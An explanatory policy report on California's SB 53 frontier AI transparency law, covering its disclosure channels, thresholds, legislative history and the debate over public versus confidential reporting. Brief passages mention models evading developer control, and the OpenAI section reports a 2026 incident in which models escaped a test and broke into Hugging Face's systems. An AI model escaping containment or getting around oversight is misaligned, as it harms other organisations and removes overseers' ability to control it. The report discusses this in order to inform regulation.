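# What California's SB 53 Lets the Public Compare Across Frontier AI Developers, and What Stays Hidden

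## What the law requires, and who may read each disclosure

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law covering companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must write down how they deal with the risk of a catastrophe, publish part of what they write, and send another part to the state in confidence. The law does not license models or stop anyone from releasing one. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from Brookings, describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits it with inspiring similar frameworks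 in New York and Illinois.

The big developers were already publishing safety documents before any law required it. The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledge this, but add that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient" and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that developers' reports on their own models vary so much in depth that a reader may get the false impression that some models are safer than others. Yet the committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, also notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It is therefore an open question whether an outsider can use the information disclosed under the act to tell one named developer's safety practice from another's.

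### Who and what the act covers

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whether integer or floating-point. The European Union's AI Act sets its comparable threshold at 10^25, one-tenth as many.

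The operation count includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. So a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

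A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a company that has started a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations already qualifies. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained the pairing as a way to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies.

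The duties themselves concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines tightly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must arise from something a frontier developer does with a frontier model: building it, storing it, using it or releasing it. The act also sets a floor on the harm, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost, and the developer's conduct must contribute to that harm in a material way. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these things:

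- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

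The definition covers a small part of what people worry about in AI. The committee staff listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among the harms already occurring, and hardly any of these would meet the definition. A developer's filings under SB 53 would not have to show how well it handles them.

### Five channels out of the developer

SB 53 covers five kinds of disclosure. Two are public and three go to the state, though employees can also make theirs within the company.

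| Channel | Who files | When | Who may read it | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Standing document; yearly review; material changes go online within 30 days, with a justification | Anyone | The document, less redactions |
| Transparency report: basic facts about a model and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone | The report, often inside a system card (the developer's own report on a model), less redactions |
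| Incident report: one of four kinds of critical safety incident | All frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which may pass it on within government, as may the Attorney General | Anonymised totals at most, in a yearly report from 2027 |
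| Internal-use summary: any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | Nothing |
| Employee report: a serious danger or a breach of the act | Covered employees, meaning those whose job is the risk of critical safety incidents | At any time | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company; the state may pass it on within government | Anonymised totals at most, in a yearly report from 2027 |

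The Legislature also exempted the last three channels from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request state agencies' files. Its stated reason was that disclosing the contents could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

The internal-use summary is the least open of the five disclosures. The Attorney General and Cal OES may forward incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies or other state agencies. The act has no such provision for internal-use summaries and does not require a yearly digest of them.

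The act directs Cal OES and the Attorney General to produce two yearly digests, starting 1 January 2027, and send them to the Legislature and the Governor. Committee staff described the digests as public summaries, but the act does not require anyone to post them. Whether or not they are published, they will not identify the developer involved in an incident or complaint.

Employee reports can also cover more models than the other disclosures. For these reports, the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, which the framework and release reports may not cover.

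### How lawmakers drew the line

SB 53 is Wiener's second attempt. His earlier bill, SB 1047, went much further and passed the legislature in 2024, but did not become law. According to the committee staff's summary, it would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models and covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The public would have seen redacted versions of the resulting records, and the Attorney General could have requested the full copies.

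Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The resulting approach was "trust but verify", which Ziosi describes as letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency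 Measure* that SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, would become a disclosure law based on that approach.

The bill of that month would have made outside comparison easier than the act does. The committee's first analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated 16 July, shows developers having to:

- publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they set themselves;
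- describe their safety protocol "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments;
- state in each release report how much access an outside evaluator had before release, whether that evaluator was independent, and what the developer had forbidden it to disclose;
- explain the decision to release a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk.

At that hearing, the committee added a requirement for independent audits. Starting in 2030, an outside firm would have checked each year whether a developer was following its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine this. A high-level summary would have gone to the Attorney General and appeared in a yearly public report.

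The argument for audits came from the California Report. In the passage the committee quoted, the working group argued that developers' transparency "is not sufficient without a broader ecosystem to complement it", because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of such a new technology. The committee staff compared relying on developers' own disclosures to letting students grade their own exams. But public commenters had told the working group that audits would be hard to carry out, because there were few qualified auditors, no settled standards for them to apply, and no reliable way for them to get access to the models. The committee set the 2030 start date in response to these concerns.

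By 5 September, the bill no longer required audits. Developers would submit their internal-use assessments confidentially to Cal OES instead of publishing them on their websites. They had to disclose less about outside evaluators, only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and their frameworks no longer had to address reproducibility. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so outside testers hired by a developer are not covered employees. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell.

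The September analysis attributes these changes to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. The two accounts are compatible, but neither settles whether the opponents had valid concerns about trade secrets and security. The two committee analyses show that the decision to keep internal-use summaries confidential came late, since eight weeks earlier the bill would have had developers publish the assessments under their own names.

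### Who is covered, and how anyone would know

Before comparing developers, an outsider needs to know which ones SB 53 covers, but the act provides no list. Companies do not have to register or declare themselves frontier developers. Coverage depends on how much computing power (compute) went into a model, but neither the framework nor the transparency report has to give that amount. Few developers volunteer it, so outsiders mostly have to guess.

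Brookings wrote that no current foundation model meets the law's threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above current training runs. In the same passage, it estimated that about five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company must be a frontier developer before its revenue can make it a large frontier developer. Both claims could be true if all of these companies had started training runs that they meant to take past 10^26 operations, but Brookings gives no evidence for that.

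The first claim looks wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26. It labels the Grok-3 figure high-precision. That estimate would have to be more than four times too high for Grok-3 to fall below the threshold, so at least one publicly known model was over it by the middle of 2025.

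Beyond Grok-3 the picture gets murky fast:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | Against the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Over |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 | Speculative | Could be either side |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Under, but within the margin of error |
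| o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No figure | Speculative | Unknown |

When a developer gives too little information, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Multiplying the GPT-4.5 figure by 2.2 gives 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

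Epoch declined to use the method on reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of extra reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, because their scores may relate to compute differently. SB 53 counts that reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 threshold, so outsiders would most want a compute estimate for these models.

Outsiders also disagree about which developers have crossed the compute threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier version of the bill, named OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed it. Epoch's table lists no OpenAI model above it. Epoch has no figure for several OpenAI models, so both sources could be right, but a reader cannot tell whether they are.

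Some of this doubt about coverage should fade, because training runs have been growing and Epoch's table stops at models from mid-2025, before the act took effect. There is probably no longer serious doubt that the act covers the largest laboratories. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. In a separate study of how many models will cross such thresholds, Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

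Doubt about whether a company is covered will last longer for companies near the threshold. Brookings mentions critics who fear that a company might keep its training just under 10^26 operations to avoid the law. Without a published figure, outsiders couldn't tell if this happened. A company that publishes a framework under SB 53 shows that it considers itself covered, but when a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is below the threshold or breaking the law.

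It can also be unclear whether a developer meets the revenue test. The $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue, and the law firm Steptoe warned in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. The act defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control, so a large minority stake would not be enough by itself. Whether an investor controls a start-up often depends on shareholder agreements, which are usually private.

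A more basic dispute is whether the test should consider company size at all. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that it should not, and that the law should apply according to a model's risk. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small entity can build a hugely influential model. Their argument had support in the California Report, which cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer. Newsom had also criticised SB 1047's focus on the biggest spenders when he vetoed it, and SB 53 kept that focus.

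Supporters of the revenue threshold argue that without it, a company with little revenue would have the same paperwork as one with billions. The Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and may then require a new law. Readers comparing developers have less information about small frontier developers, which need not publish a safety framework or any summary of their risk assessments.

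The law's requirements depend on a model's stage of development as well as its developer's size. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but its transparency report is due only when it releases the model, and letting an outside party test the model does not count as release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend the act to cover models still in training or evaluation.

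The Legislature anticipated the verification problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must weigh "external verifiability", among other factors, with the aim of definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The phrase echoes the California Report, which had compared thresholds on when a company can know its status, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can confirm it. Under the July bill, the Attorney General would have weighed the same factor and then changed the definition by regulation. Under the enacted law, the department only advises, and the Legislature would have to pass another bill to change the definitions. In November 2026, Ziosi still listed which companies to cover among the design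 choices that California faces.

### Four questions for any disclosure

The Department of Technology's criterion works for more than thresholds. Checking is the last of four things that have to go right before a disclosure helps anyone compare developers:

1. Is the item published?
2. Is it tied to a named developer?
3. Is it the same item, in the same terms, across developers?
4. Can an outsider check it?

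An item that gets through the first three is publicly comparable. The fourth decides how much weight the comparison can bear.

Training compute shows how the test works. Most developers fail the first question because they don't disclose the figure. When a company or its chief executive does disclose it, the second question is easy. The third is harder because one company's figure may include reinforcement learning while another's may cover only the original training run. For the fourth, outsiders have estimates like Epoch's, which can separate Grok-3 from GPT-4 but can't establish which side of the compute threshold GPT-4.5 falls on. A model's release date, which every transparency report must include, passes all four questions but provides no information about safety.

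SB 53 keeps developers' internal-use summaries confidential. Incident and employee reports are also confidential, though the public may see yearly totals. The Legislature required those totals to be anonymous, so they can't be used to compare named developers. Frameworks and transparency reports must be published under each developer's name. The act sets the topics they cover but not the terms they use, so whether they can be compared depends on what developers choose to write. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits of each large developer from 2030, but the signed act has nothing in their place.

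## Three views on what should be public and what confidential

SB 53 makes safety frameworks and release reports public and sends nearly everything else to the state in confidence. Some people think this division is about right for now. Others think it hides too much and leaves nobody to check what companies do publish. A third group, mostly technology trade associations and the Trump administration, would rather have one federal rule than a California one.

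### Why publish a safety plan at all

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) state that idea most fully in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argue that once companies disclose their safety measures and someone verifies the disclosures, any company that deviates from good practice will stand out and draw scrutiny. Every company then has a reason to keep up with the best, which they call a "race to the top". They also expect the courts to add pressure, because companies with open, verified safety practices should face less litigation and those with suspect practices should face more.

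For public comparison to change a developer's behaviour, the developer has to publish what it does, and a reader has to notice that another developer does something different. Then someone the company cares about, such as a customer, journalist, judge or legislator, has to respond to the difference in a way that hurts the company. The company also has to expect that response early enough to change what it does.

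Competitors and critics can press a developer only on what they can see. A filing that only state officials read may lead those officials to act, but it can't prompt this outside pressure. The trade groups that fear for their members' secrets also assume that outsiders will act on what they read, and they worry that rivals and attackers will be among the readers.

There is little evidence that letting the public compare companies leads those companies to improve. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are "often difficult to measure as they are diffuse and indirect". There is better evidence that outsiders can make the comparisons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites two scorecards that grade named companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on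 extreme risks from AI, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A tracker of the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. So outsiders can already tell companies apart on some items, but a race to the top also requires companies with low grades to improve in response.

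Making frameworks public could also weaken them, because a company that sees a rival publish a looser one without consequences learns that it can loosen its own.

### The case that the line is about right

Bommasani and colleagues treat what a company should disclose and to whom as separate decisions. They favor disclosure to the public by default, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and governments have limited staff to look for them. They saw a lot of room for improvement, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they make public. The average scores were 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how companies reduce them.

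They would make exceptions for some material. They argue that general facts about a model's risks can be public, but details of a specific vulnerability should go first to the people who can fix it. A company can publish information its competitors already have with almost no commercial harm. Sensitive commercial information can go to the government, if the government can keep it safe.

Incident reports are a further exception, because people will describe their own failures less freely if the description appears in the press under their name. The paper's model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration and which keeps reports confidential. The paper also cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, so the argument for confidentiality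 applies mainly to how much a company writes and how it handles an event that might not qualify.

The Legislature had to justify the confidentiality it chose. As it acknowledged in the bill's digest, California's constitution allows a law to limit access to public records only if the law includes findings that identify the interest at stake and the need to protect it. The Legislature cited public safety, which is a good reason to keep an unpatched security flaw confidential. That reason fits the internal-use summaries less well, since a summary of a risk assessment looks more like the general information that Bommasani and colleagues thought safe to publish.

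Defenders also like the freedom the act leaves companies. It sets no standards for a framework, but it holds a company to whatever the company writes there, as *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explained. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to meet its reporting obligations or makes false or misleading statements. In the Carnegie report of November 2026, Scott Singer and his co-authors explain this design by arguing that rules written too early may lock in methods that turn out not to work, while rules written too late leave the public exposed. The state should therefore first use the law to gather evidence from the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise.

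There may also be a constitutional reason for the light touch. Bommasani and colleagues point out that American courts are more likely to uphold compelled disclosure when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Requiring every developer to express its judgements about risk in the state's categories would make disclosures easier to compare, but the requirement would probably also be easier to challenge in court.

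Among companies, Anthropic (2025) gave the clearest defence, endorsing the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety work and disclosures as their models grew more powerful. A law keeps openness from putting any company at a disadvantage, because its rivals have to be open too.

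Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025) that the act would keep commitments from being "abandoned quietly". A developer can still drop a commitment, as long as it posts the change within 30 days and gives a justification. The act holds Anthropic to its compliance framework, but the company describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go further than the law requires. Anyone comparing Anthropic's promises with another company's therefore needs to know which document a promise comes from.

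Anthropic was open about its interest in the bill. It said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals were already doing, so the added burden on Anthropic was probably small. But in its endorsement, it also asked that the law require developers to publicly disclose "greater detail about the tests, evaluations, and mitigations they undertake", and said that sharing such detail had strengthened its own work.

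Several people who developed the "trust but verify" approach have since gone to work for AI developers or the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California working group and helped write the Carnegie report of November 2026, became Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of its writers, went to Cal OES, which receives the confidential filings. According to the report's notes, all three did their work on it before they moved. The moves don't change the merit of their arguments, but they do mean that the report, the companies and the state are not three independent sources of support for the same design. CSIS similarly observes that the same few companies and experts helped shape many frontier AI rules. Rishi Bommasani, for example, worked on both the California Report and the European Union's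 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Nobody in this camp calls SB 53 complete. Singer and his co-authors wrote in the Carnegie report that it "should not" be the last word. They want a stronger system for evaluating models, and they want the government to receive more information on serious incidents. Singer and Phillips-Robins had already written in October 2025 that the threshold for reporting an incident was much higher than in earlier drafts, and that governments might learn less as a result.

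### The case that nobody checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group usually known as ARI, set out the opposing case in November 2025. It called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" and then listed what the law lacks:

- a systematic way to verify that companies do what they have promised;
- any minimum standard for the promises;
- a way for an agency to update the rules;
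- power to respond to an emergency.

ARI wrote that without verification, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and will probably catch only fairly egregious cases. The fines don't change that, since the Attorney General can seek one only after finding out that something is wrong. They are also small, as a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold.

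On standards, ARI argued that the act doesn't stop a large company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. This is a good objection to the law as a way to protect the public but a weaker one to the law as a means of comparison, because readers could easily tell that company from its rivals. Comparison is harder when a company publishes a long, careful document without making any commitment that readers could hold it to.

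ARI was arguing against SB 53 as a model for Congress, and two of its complaints have less force in California. ARI conceded that a busy state legislature can amend its own laws fairly easily, and the emergency powers it had in mind were federal. Its complaints about missing verification and missing standards apply equally in California, and they are the two that affect whether an outsider can compare developers.

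ARI's best evidence comes from the report that SB 53's defenders rely on. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the history of tobacco. From 1966 American cigarette packs had to carry a warning, but after the companies lobbied, it was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies' own research had confirmed the harm, yet they spent years telling the public that the science was unsettled. So an industry can comply with a disclosure rule and still mislead people. Bommasani and colleagues also cite ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. They say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

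The same paper considered the charge of "transparency washing", meaning that companies disclose a great deal and nothing changes. It argued that publication can lead to accountability when governments, journalists and researchers work from "clear standards". SB 53 sets no standards for the content of its disclosures, so the critics can fairly say that this argument doesn't cover the law.

Critics also complain that the act keeps too much secret, an objection ARI hardly mentions. The complaint comes mainly from the changes of summer 2025, when lawmakers moved the internal-use assessments from company websites to a confidential file. As Newsom signed the bill, Winshell wrote in the *San Francisco Public Press* that the law "trades away safety and liability provisions". Newsom himself was lukewarm by then, saying in a remark ARI quotes that the bill "does a little, not enough".

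Fixing one of these complaints wouldn't fix the other. If California published every confidential filing, the public would have more documents that companies had written about themselves, but no way to check them. Auditors who reported only to the Attorney General would check the companies' claims but give outsiders nothing new to compare. Bills in several states provide for auditors, and Illinois has passed its bill.

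### The case for one federal rule

Opponents of state regulation make three points. The first is that SB 53 requires too much disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, which tracks AI companies' positions, recorded in November 2025 that TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed the bill as too broad. TechNet feared that the required disclosures could expose trade secrets or make security weaknesses worse. Other trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against the bill when Anthropic endorsed it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. Second, critics said that the paperwork would burden developers and slow innovation. Third, opponents argue that if every state writes its own rules, companies will spend effort complying with each set without making anything safer.

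The objection about secrets is stronger against the act's confidential reports than against its public disclosures. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They are presumably franker in what they send to the state, which collects in one office, Cal OES. An attacker who wanted to know several developers' worries about their own models would learn more by breaching that office than by reading the companies' websites. Bommasani and colleagues thought that companies could share sensitive material with a government "at little risk", but only if the government's own information security is good.

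They also argued that sharing this information would add only modest expense, because companies already produce much of it for their own use. That is plausible for the very large companies that carry most of the act's duties, but it leaves out the time lawyers spend deciding what to redact.

Duplication is a bigger problem for incident reports than for safety frameworks. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals from American states, the European Union and industry, and found that all of them included a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risks. One document can meet much of what several regulators require, and Anthropic wrote its compliance framework to serve both SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements." Deadlines for incident reports differ by jurisdiction. New York's law allows 72 hours, California's allows 15 days, and the European code sets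 four deadlines between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

SB 53 already addresses part of this problem. Cal OES can accept a report made under a similar federal standard in place of a Californian one. The act also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk.

For anyone trying to compare developers, the stronger argument for a federal rule is that a single national form could get every company to report the same items in the same terms. States that define incidents and risks slightly differently will not produce comparable reports. Trade groups seldom make this argument.

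Whether a federal rule would produce it depends on what the rule says, and as of mid-2026 there wasn't one. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. CSIS describes what the administration did next. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. Then Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the administration briefly considered requiring a government review before release. The order it issued in June instead lets companies choose whether to give federal evaluators access to a model before launch.

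Under that arrangement, officials see the model, but the public gets no document from the developer. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would instead require large developers to publish their frameworks and system cards, and would make lying about compliance an explicit offence. Both are federal approaches to frontier AI, so a company's support for "a federal standard" is weak evidence of how much it would let the public see. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring publication itself, safety frameworks would become voluntary again in California.

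CSIS concludes that Washington should learn from the states instead of blocking them. The heavier state bills failed and the lighter ones passed, and its researchers treat this as useful information about what a national law could look like. Newsom made a similar argument when he signed SB 53. He said California could offer a blueprint "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework", according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*.

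Someone can prefer federal rules without being in this camp. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it preferred a federal approach but supported SB 53 because powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The Future of Life Institute read this as a departure from the company's earlier defence of state regulation. It may only mean that Anthropic objects to removing state rules before something replaces them.

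### What OpenAI opposed, and what it asked for

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and several outlets described this as a reversal. Constantin wrote that the company had once fought the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the request a surprising change for a company that had "opposed the bill in 2024".

That date doesn't fit SB 53, which belongs to the legislative session that began in 2025. The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI argued that duties such as third-party evaluation and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. This was a change from 2023, when OpenAI publicly called for the licensing of powerful models.

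In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, warning that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. It urged him to align California with federal and international guidelines instead of adding requirements. According to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI, the letter didn't name SB 53. The outlet concludes that OpenAI changed its emphasis rather than withdrawing any documented opposition to this particular law. The Future of Life Institute's table supports that reading, listing "No public stance" on SB 53 for OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

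This is accurate as far as the record shows, but a little generous. SB 53 was the frontier AI bill on its way to the governor that summer, so a letter urging him not to add more state requirements was an argument against the bill, whether or not OpenAI cited it by number.

During 2026 OpenAI began to argue for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that Congress can later use as the foundation for a national standard. The August request followed from that idea and from the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now supports SB 53 and wants two additions. Developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to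 strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models can't get around internal controls.

Both additions concern what a company must watch for and guard against. Neither would require developers to publish more, so OpenAI's request would not change what is public and what is confidential. By 18 August OpenAI had already said that it was expanding its own monitoring and tightening containment. Like Anthropic's endorsement, its request would therefore mostly extend to competitors what the company had already started doing. Constantin called OpenAI the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Anthropic had asked for more detailed disclosure a year earlier, when the law was still a bill.

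### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to questions that the published documents, the text of the act and the events of 2026 can at least partly answer:

- Can a reader compare the frameworks? Defenders expect that holding each company to its own text will produce commitments worth reading side by side. ARI expects that without a minimum standard it won't.
- Can a reader compare the release reports? Anthropic endorsed the bill and still thought that it asked for too little detail about tests.
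- How much do redactions remove? TechNet feared that the act would expose secrets. If developers redact freely, that fear was misplaced, and the public versions may be too thin to use.
- What does incident reporting reveal? The case for confidentiality assumes that companies will be candid with the state in return. The high bar for a reportable incident may mean that there is little to be candid about.
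- Do the confidential channels do anything for the public? They might, if officials act on what they read or the yearly digests carry real information.
- Can anyone check the claims? Bommasani and colleagues built their race to the top on disclosures that are both public and verified, and SB 53 requires only that they be public.

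## Whether published safety frameworks can be compared

Developers' safety frameworks cover much the same subjects, because SB 53 lists ten that every large frontier developer must address. It is harder to tell which developer has promised more, since the act lets each company choose its own thresholds, units and level of detail, and two of the leading companies keep a second safety policy alongside the one they wrote for California.

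### Ten topics and no template

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the duty, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. In it, the developer has to describe how it approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
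3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders;
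8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The section requires developers only to describe their approach, so a developer can satisfy the second item with very high thresholds or low ones, provided it writes them down. The only guidance on form is that the thresholds "may include" several tiers. The section doesn't specify whether to express a threshold in deaths, dollars, test scores or hours of expert work, or how much detail to give. The item on third parties is just as open, and CSIS concludes that the final text leaves the use of outside evaluators optional. Illinois's law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation.

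Two of the ten topics could lead companies to use common terms without state action. If several developers adopted the same technical standard, they would all use the same vocabulary when they wrote about the first topic. That doesn't seem close to happening. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. But it names them only as documents that inform OpenAI's approach, so a reader can't tell what the company does because of them.

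Security comes closer to having a common scale. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, devised security levels that grade a company's defences by the kind of attacker they should stop. Google adopted a standard it calls Security Level 2+ in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, this standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. Anthropic refers to RAND's fourth level in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but as a recommendation to the whole industry for some of the more dangerous capabilities, not as a commitment of its own. OpenAI lists controls such as encryption, multi-party approval and outside audits, without giving a level. All three companies cover security, but a reader still can't rank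 their security.

Uncertainty about how to assess risk is a good reason not to fix the tests in law, but a weaker reason to let every company pick its own definitions and units. Anthropic admits in the same policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A state agency drafting a form in 2025 would probably have known no more.

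### Two documents, one of them binding

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. The company was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary. The company confirms in a footnote to the policy's July 2026 version that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

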